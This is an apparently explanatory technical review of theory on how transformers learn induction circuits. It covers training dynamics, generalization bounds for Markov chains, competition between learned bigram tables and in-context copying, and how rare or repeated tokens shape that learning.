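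$$f(s_{1:T}) = X^\top\, \text{softmax}\Big(\text{softmax}(A^{(1)})\, X\, A^{(2)\top} x_T\Big),$$

where row $i$ of $X$ is the one-hot vector of the token at position $i$, $x_T$ is the vector of the last token, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

Training starts from $A^{(1)} = 0$ and $A^{(2)} = \beta_0 I$ with a small $\beta_0$, so the second layer already matches equal tokens weakly. The first stage trains only $A^{(1)}$. Apart from small errors and the effect of the softmax, the gradient pushes position $i$ to attend to position $j$ with a strength proportional to

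$$g_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'|s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\Big] - 1 ,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the long-run frequency of token $s'$ in the chain. Suppose that position $i$ holds $s'$ and receives a tag for $s$ from position $j$. When the last token is also $s$, the second layer gives position $i$ extra weight and so raises the probability of $s'$. This lowers the loss if $s'$ is more common after $s$ than it is overall, which is what the fraction measures.

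For the parent, $g_{i,p(i)}$ is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For any other earlier position $j$, $g_{i,j}$ is at most the average of the parent's and $s_j$'s mutual information with $s_i$. The parent gets the strongest push because other earlier tokens are related to $s_i$ only through it, and so reveal less about $s_i$.

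A small example shows what the assumptions contribute. Suppose there are two tokens, and a chain repeats the current token with probability $q$. The push towards the position $k$ steps back then works out as the average of $(2q-1)^{k+1}$ over the training chains. If half the chains have $q = 0.9$ and half have $q = 0.1$, the values are:

| Position attended to | Strength of the push |
|---|---|
| The current position | 0 |
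| One step back | 0.64 |
| Two steps back | 0 |
| Three steps back | 0.41 |

The odd powers cancel between the two kinds of chain. If every chain had $q = 0.9$, nothing would cancel, and the current position would get the strongest push, 0.8. The head would then learn that tokens tend to repeat, and the circuit would never form. Nichani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each transition probability averages $1/S$ over the training chains. Edelman and colleagues saw the same alternating pattern in ordinary two-layer transformers, whose first layer for a time attended more to positions an odd number of tokens back.

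By the end of the first stage, each position with a parent puts at least $1 - O(1/T)$ of its attention on that parent. The second stage trains $A^{(2)}$, which grows in the direction $I - \frac{1}{S}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, the identity matrix with the average of each row subtracted. It grows until matching positions score higher than others by an amount of order $\log T$. For Markov chains, the final loss is within order $\log T / T^{c\gamma}$ of the minimum, where $c$ is an unspecified constant and $\gamma$ comes from the assumption that every transition has a probability above $\gamma/S$.

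### The exact statement about new chains

A second theorem concerns a new chain $\tilde\pi$ that the training distribution might never produce. It has a single condition, that $\tilde\pi(s'|s) \ge \gamma/S$ for every pair of tokens. On a sequence from this chain with the same length and the same parents as in training, the trained model satisfies, with probability at least 0.99,

$$\max_{s'} \big| f(s_{1:T})_{s'} - \tilde\pi(s'|s_T) \big| \;\le\; C\,\frac{\log T}{T^{c\gamma}} ,$$

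where $C$ depends polynomially on $1/\gamma$ and $S$. (For other arrangements of parents, an effective length replaces $T$ in the denominator.)

In the two-token example, the training chains repeat the current token either 90% or 10% of the time. The theorem also covers a chain unlike either of these, in which B follows A 70% of the time and A follows B 20%.

The theorem doesn't cover the trigger tokens of Bietti and colleagues. If a token A always has the same successor within a sequence, every other transition from A has probability zero, which violates the theorem's lower bound on transition probabilities. A counting circuit should do well on such sequences, perhaps better than on noisy ones, so this is a limitation of the proof and probably not of the circuit.

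The bound can also be very weak. If the exponent $c\gamma$ were 0.1 and $C$ were 1, the right-hand side would exceed 1 for all but the shortest sequences until $T$ reached about $3 \times 10^{15}$. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the theorem would give no information about sequences of realistic length. The theorem is still useful because it shows what the weights converge to and why the choice of training chains matters so little.

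### When several tokens have to match

In many sequences the next token depends on more than one earlier token, called its parents. Nichani and colleagues found in experiments that in transformers with several heads, each head learns to attend to a different parent, but they left the proof open. The proof is difficult because heads with identical starting weights receive identical gradients, so they can't specialize unless something makes them differ.

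Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, start each head with a preference for a different position. In their model, the first layer has a head for each of the last $M$ positions and uses relative position encoding. A feed-forward layer then decides which of the copied tokens matter. For each set $\mathcal{S}$ of up to $D$ heads, it has a trainable coefficient $c_\mathcal{S}$. The similarity between an earlier position $l$ and the position to predict, $T+1$, is

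$$\sum_{\mathcal{S}} p_\mathcal{S} \prod_{h \in \mathcal{S}} \langle v_l^{(h)}, v_{T+1}^{(h)} \rangle, \qquad p_\mathcal{S} = \frac{c_\mathcal{S}^2}{\sum_{\mathcal{S}'} c_{\mathcal{S}'}^2} ,$$

where $v_l^{(h)}$ is what head $h$ has copied to position $l$. If each head copies exactly one token, the product is 1 when all the tokens in the set agree and 0 otherwise. The second attention layer has a single trainable number $a$ that multiplies the similarity.

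Training has three stages:

1. The feed-forward layer learns which tokens must match. The coefficient of one set, $\mathcal{S}^*$, outgrows all the others exponentially fast.
2. The heads in $\mathcal{S}^*$ concentrate their attention on their own tokens. The remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to time.
3. The number $a$ grows, quickly at first and then slowly. The proof follows it up to $(\log T)/8$.

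The winning set may omit some of the true parents. If the vocabulary has $d$ tokens and all combinations of tokens are equally common in the long run, $\mathcal{S}^*$ is the set that maximizes $I(\mathcal{S})/d^{|\mathcal{S}|}$, where $I(\mathcal{S})$ is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the next token and the tokens in the set. With a three-token vocabulary, a second matching token is worth including only if it more than triples the information, because each additional token that must match leaves only about a third as many earlier positions to count.

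Chen and colleagues argue that the stages would also occur in ordinary training, because the three parts learn at different speeds. They tested this with three tokens, a window of three positions and parents one and two steps back. When all the weights trained together, the feed-forward layer first gave the largest share to the wrong pair of positions, two and three steps back. The correct pair overtook it later, as the loss fell sharply, but its share $p_{\mathcal{S}^*}$ reached only about 0.6. The run with separate stages matched the theory more closely, but each head began with about 91% of its attention on its own token, so much of what the second stage is meant to learn was already in place.

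### New chains and new lengths for the larger circuit

Chen and colleagues prove a lemma about new chains that covers every chain the training distribution can produce, however rarely. With probability $1 - O(1/T)$, the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and those of an ideal counting rule is of order $T^{-1/8}$. The proof uses only two properties of the chain, a lower bound on its transition probabilities and a limit on how long its past affects its future. The lemma therefore probably also holds for chains that have these properties but that the training distribution cannot produce.

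The ideal rule counts what followed earlier matches on $\mathcal{S}^*$, so the lemma guarantees accurate predictions only if the positions in this set are informative enough about the next token. Suppose training selected only the previous token because the token two steps back was rarely informative. On a chain where the token two steps back carries all the information, the model would count accurately but predict badly, even with a longer context. The theorem of Nichani and colleagues avoids this problem because with one parent, the selected position is always the right one.

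The rate is slow here as well. $T^{-1/8}$ is 0.56 for 100 tokens and 0.18 for a million. At 100 tokens, the proof applies only for $a$ up to 0.58. At that value, a matching position gets 1.8 times the attention of any other.

Chen and colleagues have no theorem for new lengths, but they trained a model on sequences of 100 tokens and tested it on sequences of 10 to 1,000. The test chains were also more random than the training chains, which were almost deterministic. The loss tended to fall as the sequences got longer, apart from a small rise just above 100 tokens for the most random chains. The proof requires a positive lower bound on transition probabilities, which the training distribution in this experiment lacks, so the circuit seems to work under weaker assumptions than those of the proof.

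Counting should in fact carry over to longer contexts more easily than copying does. If a fraction $m$ of the earlier positions match, they receive a share

$$\frac{m e^a}{m e^a + 1 - m}$$

of the attention. This doesn't depend on the length, because in a Markov chain the matches become more numerous at the same rate as everything else. When only one earlier position is right, its share shrinks as the context grows. The good results on 1,000 tokens are therefore weak evidence about copying a name that appeared once.

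### Variants of the proof

*What One Cannot, Two Can* comes closer to a standard transformer by keeping softmax attention, relative positions and, in the second stage of training, normalization. The paper first trains a set of position weights and then a single attention strength, and obtains a bound on the loss of the same form, $\log(T+1)/(T+1)^{c\gamma}$. The trained model's predictions also approach the in-context frequencies as sequences get longer. However, the proof assumes that the feed-forward layer already works perfectly, and it covers only chains in which one token matters.

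Edelman and colleagues analyse a simplified model without softmax and with two tokens, in which all entries of the second layer start equal. The first gradient step makes the diagonal of the matching matrix larger than the rest, while the position weights still favour the current token. The second step makes "one step back" the strongest position. The order is reversed in Nichani and colleagues' proof, where the first layer can learn first because the matching matrix starts as a small multiple of the identity. Two steps are enough to reach the counting rule if training switches to especially informative chains for the second. Edelman and colleagues don't state a bound for new chains, but a model that counts exactly would need none beyond the statistical error.

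In the small model studied in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. This result concerns training speed, not error on new data.

A guarantee about a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs doesn't imply that the model learned an induction circuit. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can recover the weights of the "teacher" model that generated its training answers. Its loss on shifted inputs is then at most a small $\epsilon$ above the teacher's. In one of the tasks covered, the teacher always selects tokens from the same set of positions. A model that copies this teacher perfectly has learned a positional rule, and it performs only as well on new data as that rule does.

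### An exact formula for failure

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, calculate how badly a trained attention layer does when the items change. Each sequence lists items with numerical labels and ends with a query, an item whose label the model must give. The items come from a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$. The label of $x$ is $\langle w, x\rangle$, with a new random $w$ in every sequence. The model can solve the task by finding the query's earlier occurrence and copying its label, which is the second half of an induction circuit. The first half isn't needed because each label is already attached to its item.

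Their formulas for the attention scores amount to a trained QK matrix of

$$Q = \kappa\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K v_k v_k^\top - \bar v \bar v^\top\Big), \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^K v_k ,$$

where $\kappa$ grows as the training error shrinks. The sum is a lookup table with one entry per training item. The subtracted term has the same form as the one in the matrix $A^{(2)}$ of Nichani and colleagues. All training items have the same overlap with $\bar v$, so this direction doesn't help to tell them apart, and training leaves it out.

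The test replaces the items with another perpendicular set $u_1, \dots, u_K$. If the layer gives item $u_n$ a share $a_n$ of its attention when the query is $u_k$, its average squared error is

$$(1-a_k)^2 + \sum_{n \neq k} a_n^2 ,$$

up to a constant factor. There are two cases in which the attention is completely even and the model does no better than guessing. If the new items are all perpendicular to the old ones, every score is zero. This agrees with the earlier calculation for small vocabularies in large embeddings.

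In the second case, the new items all lie in the span of the training items. Suppose there are four training items, one new item is $\bar v = \frac12(v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4)$, and the other three are perpendicular combinations of the same vectors. The layer recognizes those three exactly as well as the training items, but a query for $\bar v$ gets equal attention on all four new items. Averaging the error over the new items would hide the complete failure on $\bar v$.

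Deng and colleagues also study how training the layer further on the new items affects the old ones. They assume that each new item $u_k$ overlaps only with its old counterpart $v_k$, by an amount $r_k$. An old item's score against itself then rises in proportion to $r_k^2$. Its false match with another old item $n$ falls if $r_k$ and $r_n$ have the same sign and rises if the signs differ. In a simulation with two items, one of them unchanged, further training helped the old task when the other new item's overlap with its counterpart was positive or slightly negative, and harmed it when the two pointed in almost opposite directions.

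### What each result assumes

The table compares the main proofs about training, including that of Kawata and colleagues on varied distances.

| Work | What is trained, in order | Shift covered | Assumptions that carry the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | First-layer positions, then token matching | Any chain with transitions above a lower bound | One parent per token, matching starts as a small identity, average transitions equal |
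| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward layer, first attention layer, second attention layer | Any chain that the training distribution can produce, relative to a counting rule | Each head starts with its own preferred position, transitions above a lower bound |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | First-layer positions, then one attention strength | New chains with transitions above a lower bound | Perfect feed-forward layer, one relevant earlier token |
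| Edelman and colleagues | Matching in the first step, positions in the second | None stated | No softmax, two tokens, informative chains in the second step |
| Kawata and colleagues | OV matrix, then QK matrix, one step each | New distances within the maximum length | Previous token supplied in the input, sufficiently varied distances |
| Deng and colleagues | One QK matrix | New items, with an exact error that can be as bad as guessing | One layer, perpendicular items, labels attached to items |

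### Shifts without a guarantee

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent produces a two-layer induction circuit that works on sequences longer than those in training. In the model of Nichani and colleagues, $A^{(1)}$ has one row for each training position and none for later positions. The length theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it idealizes training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) concern multi-step reasoning tasks.

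The two-layer proofs for Markov chains don't cover unseen tokens either. They represent tokens as one-hot vectors, so a new token has no entry in the matching matrix. Boix-Adserà and colleagues have a theorem that covers unseen names, but they train only the output layer of their network.

Under the theorems, the transition probabilities can change freely, but the earlier position that each token depends on also has to stay the same. If every training chain depends on the previous token, the first layer learns to look one step back. On a chain that depends on the token two steps back, the model would still count the successors of the wrong token.

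The proofs for both layers also use the average gradient over all possible training sequences, which corresponds to unlimited data, so they can't explain why Song and colleagues' copying model needed about 740 different patterns.

Most importantly for the choice between solutions, the reduced models cannot store a table of global bigrams, because their output is always a weighted average of tokens in the context. Nichani and colleagues also assume that, averaged over all training chains, every token is equally likely to follow every other, so such a table would be useless. Their theorem shows that gradient descent finds the circuit without this simpler solution, which is available in real text because some successors are far more common than others.

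## Why do models learn global bigrams before the induction circuit?

A table of global bigrams needs only one matrix, which receives a useful training signal from the first step. The induction circuit needs three matrices, and two of them receive no signal until another has learned something. As a result, models learn the global bigrams first, as Bietti and colleagues observed in a task that requires both solutions at once.

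### A task that needs both solutions

In their Shakespeare task, Bietti and colleagues compute the global bigrams $\pi(j|i)$ from how often one character follows another, using a set of 65 characters. For each new 256-character sequence, they pick a few trigger characters, typically three or five, and draw a successor for each, usually uniformly from all 65 characters. So "x" might follow every "a" in one sequence and "m" might follow every "a" in the next, while the character after any non-trigger is still drawn from the global bigrams.

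No model can predict the token that follows a trigger the first time the trigger appears, but an induction circuit can from the second time on. This is why two layers did so much better than one on repeated triggers.

To follow the learning of each part, they used their simplified transformer, whose feed-forward layer is a single matrix, $W_F$. They measured the loss separately on ordinary characters and on repeated triggers. They also measured how far the feed-forward layer's own predictions were from the global bigrams,

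$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\text{softmax}\big(W_U W_F\, w_E(k)\big)\,\Big\|\,\pi(\cdot|k)\Big),$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree.

This distance and the loss on ordinary characters fell quickly in the first iterations, while the loss on repeated triggers took longer. The induction head's OV matrix also began to store the right pairs early, but this hardly improved the predictions because the heads were not yet attending to the right places.

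### What happens when some layers are frozen

In another experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer, trained the model only on repeated triggers, and froze some of the circuit's three matrices for the first 300 iterations. The two QK matrices learned nothing while the OV matrix was frozen. The OV matrix learned the right pairs even while both QK matrices were frozen, although accuracy stayed poor.

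The induction head's QK matrix was also easier to learn with the previous-token head frozen than the previous-token head's QK matrix was with the induction head frozen. Learning therefore tends to start near the output and move back to the first layer. The order isn't strict, since training the two QK matrices together seemed to help both.

### Why the circuit has to wait

The feed-forward layer receives the current token's embedding at full strength. With fixed embeddings, the logits are linear in $W_F$, so the loss is convex in $W_F$ and gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. At the global minimum, the predicted probabilities match the global bigrams. Convexity alone doesn't make learning fast, but the gradient for a pair of tokens is nonzero from the start whenever the model predicts the wrong probability for that pair.

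The circuit's three matrices depend on one another. Let $o$ be the strength of the pairs in the induction head's OV matrix, $m$ that of the pairs in its QK matrix, and $p$ that of the pairs in the previous-token head's QK matrix. While all three are small, softmax is nearly linear, and the circuit adds about

$$\frac{o}{T}\Big[1+m\,(a_p-\bar a_p)\Big]$$

to the logit of the right successor in a context of $T$ tokens. Here $a_p$ is the share of the first head's attention that goes to the trigger from the position just after it, and $\bar a_p$ is the average of this share over all positions. The derivatives are

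$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o}\approx\frac1T,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial m}=\frac{o}{T}(a_p-\bar a_p),\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial p}=\frac{o\,m}{T}\,\frac{\partial (a_p-\bar a_p)}{\partial p}.$$

If all strengths start at zero, only $o$ can change. Once $o$ is positive, $m$ can grow, and $p$ has to wait for both.

Bietti and colleagues show that one gradient step on each matrix, in this order, can store the right pairs. They assume unlimited data, evenly distributed tokens and a large vocabulary.

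1. The OV matrix learns that a token in the context is a little more likely to be the answer. The right successor must have appeared after the first trigger, while other tokens are no more common than in any other sequence. Predictions remain almost random.
2. The induction head's QK matrix learns to match triggers. The first head still attends evenly, so every position from the trigger onwards carries a faint tag for it. If the trigger is at position 100 of 256, the tag makes up 1.0% of the mixture at position 101, compared with an average of 0.4% over all positions. This small excess is enough to learn from. But predictions are still poor, because the induction head now attends to everything from the first trigger onwards and often predicts the trigger itself.
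3. The previous-token head can now reduce the loss by making the tag stronger at the position right after the trigger.

In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the first layer can learn first because $o$ and $m$ are already positive at the start.

Even the OV matrix, which can learn from the first step, starts slowly. After one step of size $\eta$, its pairs have a strength of about $\eta/(VT)$. If all characters are equally frequent, a bigram with probability 0.3 gets a strength of $\frac{\eta}{V}(0.3-\frac1V)$ in the feed-forward layer, which is about 73 times as large for $V=65$ characters and $T=256$ positions. The feed-forward layer also applies its pairs to the current token alone, whereas the untrained head applies the OV matrix to an average over the whole context.

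### How long the delay lasts

*How Transformers Get Rich* proves, up to constant factors, how long the induction circuit is delayed in a different model. One of the model's outputs must reproduce the token two places before the current one, and the other must match an induction head's output. The tokens are numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Training fits the first layer until it attends to the previous token, and only then trains the second layer, where one head uses position and another compares content.

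The positional output improves almost at once. Its error falls by at least 99% before the error on the induction output has fallen by 1%. The induction error then stays on a plateau and drops suddenly after a time proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,T\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the positional output relative to the induction output, $\sigma$ is the small value at which all the weights start, and $w$ sets how sharply the target compares tokens.

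The logarithm appears because the attention score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight. The two weights stay equal during training, so if both are $k$, the score depends on $k^2$ and its derivative is proportional to $k$. Each weight therefore grows as $k=\sigma e^{ct}$, where $\sigma$ is its initial value and $c$ is a growth rate, and takes time of about $\log(1/\sigma)/c$ to become large. The position weight enters its score linearly, so a small initial value does not slow its growth.

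The factor $(1+\alpha)^2T$ arises because the induction output contributes little to the loss. When the target compares tokens only weakly, its output is close to an average of $T$ random numbers, which has a variance of about $1/T$. Doubling the context length or starting the weights at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 makes the plateau twice as long. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long.

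This model first learns a positional rule rather than a bigram table. The two outputs have separate heads, so the theorem compares their learning speeds without any competition between them. Since the previous-token head is already in place, the delay has a different cause from the one in the Shakespeare task. The simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues keeps its query matrices fixed, so the slow growth of a product can't cause its delay. Both causes apply to an ordinary transformer, and a well-fitted bigram table can delay the circuit further by leaving less error to correct.

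In a standard two-layer transformer trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the position weights also grew first. The query and key weights grew slowly at first, and the loss left a plateau as their growth sped up. The experiment measured only the loss and the size of the weights, so it doesn't show whether an induction circuit formed. The optimizer matters too. In a 100-dimensional version of the two-output task, plain gradient descent stayed on a plateau for the whole run, while Adam went through several plateaus and then got past them.

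### Why feed-forward layers take up the frequent successor

In ordinary text, either kind of prediction can be correct after the same word. After "John gave a book to", the next word could be "the", which often follows "to", or a name from earlier in the text. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, added this conflict to the Shakespeare task. A single fixed trigger has a new successor in each sequence, but noise sometimes replaces that successor with a generic token that is the same in all sequences. Here $\alpha$ is the probability of this replacement.

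With $\alpha=0.5$, a trained two-layer transformer correctly gave the generic token a probability of about one half. It had learned to predict that token within a few steps, and the in-context successor only later. Removing the second layer's feed-forward part raised the probability of the in-context successor to about 0.98. The association between the trigger and the generic token was therefore almost entirely in that part.

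To explain this, they analyzed a single attention layer beside a linear feed-forward layer, with the previous token supplied in the input. After one gradient step of size $\eta$, the feed-forward layer favours the generic token over all others by about $\eta\alpha$, and the attention layer by only about $\eta\alpha/V$. With $V=65$ ordinary tokens and $\alpha=0.5$, these are $0.5\eta$ and $0.008\eta$. The margins differ because the feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, while the untrained attention layer receives an average to which any one token contributes little. A larger step size for attention could make up the difference, but it would also amplify sampling noise, so the attention layer would need a number of training sequences proportional to $V$. The number needed for the feed-forward layer hardly depends on $V$.

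Once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token with the right probability, the errors on that token average out to zero and no longer train the attention. Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove that, with unlimited data, the next step makes the head attend to positions after the trigger, but less to those holding the generic token. The trained two-layer model behaved the same way. A model first trained without generic tokens attended to everything that followed a trigger, then learned to ignore the generic token after further training on data that contained it. So the table also affects what the circuit attends to.

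If the model has no feed-forward layers, the OV matrix has to hold both associations. In a simplified version with two ordinary tokens, the generic association is in the weaker direction of the trained matrix, so keeping only the strongest direction removes the generic token and leaves the correct pairs.

### Removing part of the feed-forward layers in language models

Chen, Bruna and Bietti then examined Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from its training. On 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the model began to predict "the" after about 10 steps, but preferred the right name only after about 2,000. They used LASER, an existing technique, to keep only the strongest directions of chosen feed-forward weight matrices. At step 14,000, this raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. After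 "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30.

Both examples test more than an induction circuit. In the first, the model has to choose the name that occurs only once, which takes a larger circuit. In the second, "Spain" isn't in the prompt, so the model must also have stored the answer in its weights. Still, the results show that the removed directions favoured generic words.

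Truncation had mixed results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% for Phi-3 and from 44.7% to 46.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. With eight examples, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3% for Phi-3 and from 56.0% to 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Truncation probably removes useful knowledge too, and with eight examples there may be less for it to correct.

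### How the two sources combine

When Wang and Sato combine a bigram table with their idealized circuit of strong stored pairs, the logit of token $v$ after the current token $q$ is approximately

$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi(v|q) + \tau s_v ,$$

where $s_v$ is again the share of earlier occurrences of $q$ that $v$ followed, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head's OV matrix. After softmax, the probability of $v$ is proportional to $\pi(v|q)\,e^{\tau s_v}$, so the circuit multiplies the table's probabilities instead of replacing them.

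Suppose the table gives one successor a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, and only the second has followed $q$ in the context. The circuit must then add more than $\ln(0.9/0.001)=\ln 900\approx 6.8$ to the second successor's logit to make it more likely than the first.

| Strength $\tau$ | Probability of the in-context successor | Probability of the table's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
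| 5 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 6.8 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

If every stored pair had strength 1, the circuit could add at most 1 to a logit, so it could overcome a probability ratio of at most about 2.7. A model that follows the context even when the bigram table gives another token a much higher probability must have learned much stronger pairs.

This formula depends on the share $s_v$, not the number of occurrences. A successor that followed $q$ in its only earlier occurrence gets the same boost as one that followed it in all of a hundred. If the in-context successor followed $q$ in three of four earlier occurrences and the table's most likely successor followed it in the other, the shares differ by only one half, and $\tau$ must exceed 13.6.

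Wang and Sato give pairs that never occurred in training a small minimum probability, because the logarithm of zero would rule them out whatever the context contains. If that minimum were one in a million, the circuit would have to add 13.7 to beat a successor with a stored probability of 0.9.

### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

Wang and Sato tested such a conflict with capitals and countries. They trained a two-layer transformer with relative positions on lists of correct pairs, such as "Tokyo Japan". Each of the 1,000 test prompts paired a capital repeatedly with one word, then repeatedly with another, and ended with the capital. Neither word was the capital's partner in training.

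The more often the first word followed the capital, the more often the model predicted it, and the preference switched when the two words were about equally frequent. Sometimes the model instead answered from its stored knowledge. This was more likely when the two words were equally frequent. The formula predicts this, because each word then gets a boost of only $\tau/2$. But it was also more likely when nearly all the pairs contained the same word, which the formula can't explain because it gives the context its greatest advantage in that case.

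The Shakespeare task creates a subtler conflict. The table can leave out fixed triggers, but when triggers are random, the same character can be a trigger in one sequence and an ordinary character in the next, so the model has to distinguish the two cases. Bietti and colleagues found that the trained model often followed the circuit, but tended to prefer the table's top predictions when the circuit's token was among them.

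This is a reasonable way to decide. Suppose that a character has a 10% chance of being a trigger, and that one earlier occurrence had the successor $v$. If $v$ normally follows that character 30% of the time, the pair is unremarkable, and the probability that the character is a trigger falls to

$$\frac{0.1/65}{0.1/65+0.9\times0.3}\approx 0.6\%.$$

If $v$ normally follows it only once in 10,000 times, the probability rises to 94%.

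Adding two fixed logits can't reproduce this decision, since the circuit would boost a common successor as much as a rare one. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer, which also receives the induction head's output, learns to use that output to tell the cases apart. Their measurements fit this explanation. Later in training, both the feed-forward layer and the OV matrix moved slightly away from the pairs each would store on its own.

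## How do rare, repeated and ambiguous tokens affect the induction circuit?

Once a model has memorized which token usually follows which, only the tokens that this memorization fails to predict can still train the induction circuit. Some tokens are too rare to memorize. Others are ambiguous. For example, "Turing" often follows "Alan", but in some texts the next word is "Baker". The pair must also repeat, because the circuit can only predict a pair that has already occurred in the same text.

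Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed all three effects with images in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each sequence had eight labeled handwritten characters, then a ninth whose label the model had to give. The characters came from Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or look them up in the context. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight.

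Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning by asking for the labels of new characters, which were randomly assigned, and memorization by asking for the labels of familiar characters missing from the context. A 12-layer transformer got better at in-context learning and worse at memorization when more training sequences were bursty (repeating some characters within the context), when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and when the drawings of each character varied more. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence.

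Most of these models learned either to memorize characters or to use the context, but not both. The exception was a model trained on a skewed distribution in which a character's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in many languages. It memorized the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones, but never memorized the rare ones.

### A model with two attention parameters

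Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects with two single-head attention layers and a classifier. They persisted when he reduced the attention layers to two numbers: how strongly each label attends to the item before it, and how strongly the query matches that item. He suggests that memorization and in-context learning proceed separately until one has removed most of the loss. More classes and more variation slow memorization, while repetition speeds up in-context learning.

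Reddy also explains why the circuit appears so abruptly. Let $N$ be the number of items in the context and $L$ the number of possible labels. As before, $p$, $m$ and $o$ are the strengths of the previous-token step, the matching step and the output step. When each class occurs once in the context, the loss is approximately

$$\log\big(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\big),$$

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,o,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,o,\qquad y=m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}.$$

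If all three strengths start at zero, only $o$ has a nonzero derivative, $-(L-N)/\big(L(2N+1)\big)$. With 8 items and 32 labels, the model can first learn to guess one of the labels in the context, which raises its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The derivatives for $m$ and $p$ become nonzero only after that, which is the same order as in the Shakespeare task.

If every sequence contains all the labels ($L=N$), this first step does not help and the derivative is zero. When Reddy trained on such sequences, only two of six runs learned the in-context solution.

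### A set of weights that training does not leave

Musat and colleagues calculate how much a memorized association weakens the circuit's training signal. Their sequences consist of token pairs followed by a query, as in "ab gh cd g", where the answer is h. Common tokens usually appear with a fixed partner. Rare tokens have no fixed partner and get a new random embedding in every sequence, so the model can't memorize anything about them.

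The calculation is possible because the training data have a symmetry. Suppose that the common tokens are a, b, c and d, with a and b as partners and c and d as partners. Exchanging a with b everywhere, or one pair with the other, produces sequences that are just as likely as the originals. If the weights also treat these tokens alike, the relabelled sequences give the same attention scores and the same loss. The average gradient therefore can't change under relabelling either, and the part that links common tokens must have the form

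$$G=\begin{pmatrix}x&y&z&z\\ y&x&z&z\\ z&z&x&y\\ z&z&y&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $x$ links each token to itself and $y$ links it to its partner. The constant $z$ has no effect if the embeddings sum to zero. A gradient step can then only strengthen or weaken the "same token" and "partner" links by the same amount for every token. The weights remain symmetric across tokens, so the same argument applies to the next step. By a similar argument, the only possible links between positions are those that go back a fixed number of steps within a pair.

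In a transformer with two single-head layers, the QK matrices and the output matrix then have only 28 free parameters in total: 4 in the first head, 16 in the second and 8 in the output matrix. Four of these grew appreciably during training.

| Direction | Matrix | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | First layer's QK matrix | Attend to the previous position |
| $\beta$ | Second layer's QK matrix | Match the current token with the tags |
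| $\gamma$ | Output matrix | Output the token that the second head found |
| $\delta$ | Output matrix | Output the current token's usual partner |

The directions $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ form the induction circuit. The direction $\delta$ is the memorized association, which depends only on the current token, like a bigram table.

### How much signal the memorized association leaves

Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of common tokens that have an unusual successor in the current sequence. Suppose that $\delta$ is so large that the model gives the usual partner nearly all the probability, a state that Musat and colleagues call saturated. They prove that the average gradient along the circuit's directions is then

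$$\big(f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\big)\times\text{(its value without the association)}+O\big(|V|e^{-\delta}+1/|V|\big),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

The circuit's gradient is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the circuit's effect on the logits. The association between a query and its usual partner changes only the error. It adds nothing for a rare query, so the gradient stays the same, but when a common query appears with its usual partner, the prediction is already right and the gradient almost vanishes.

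If a common query has an unusual successor, the association puts nearly all the probability on the wrong token. This barely changes the strength of the signal, because in a large vocabulary the right token would have a probability near zero even without the association, and the circuit hardly affects the wrong token's logit.

The factor equals $1-(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$, the share of queries that the association doesn't solve. Rarity and ambiguity are interchangeable in this formula.

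| Rare tokens $f_r$ | Unusual successors $f_v$ | Remaining gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
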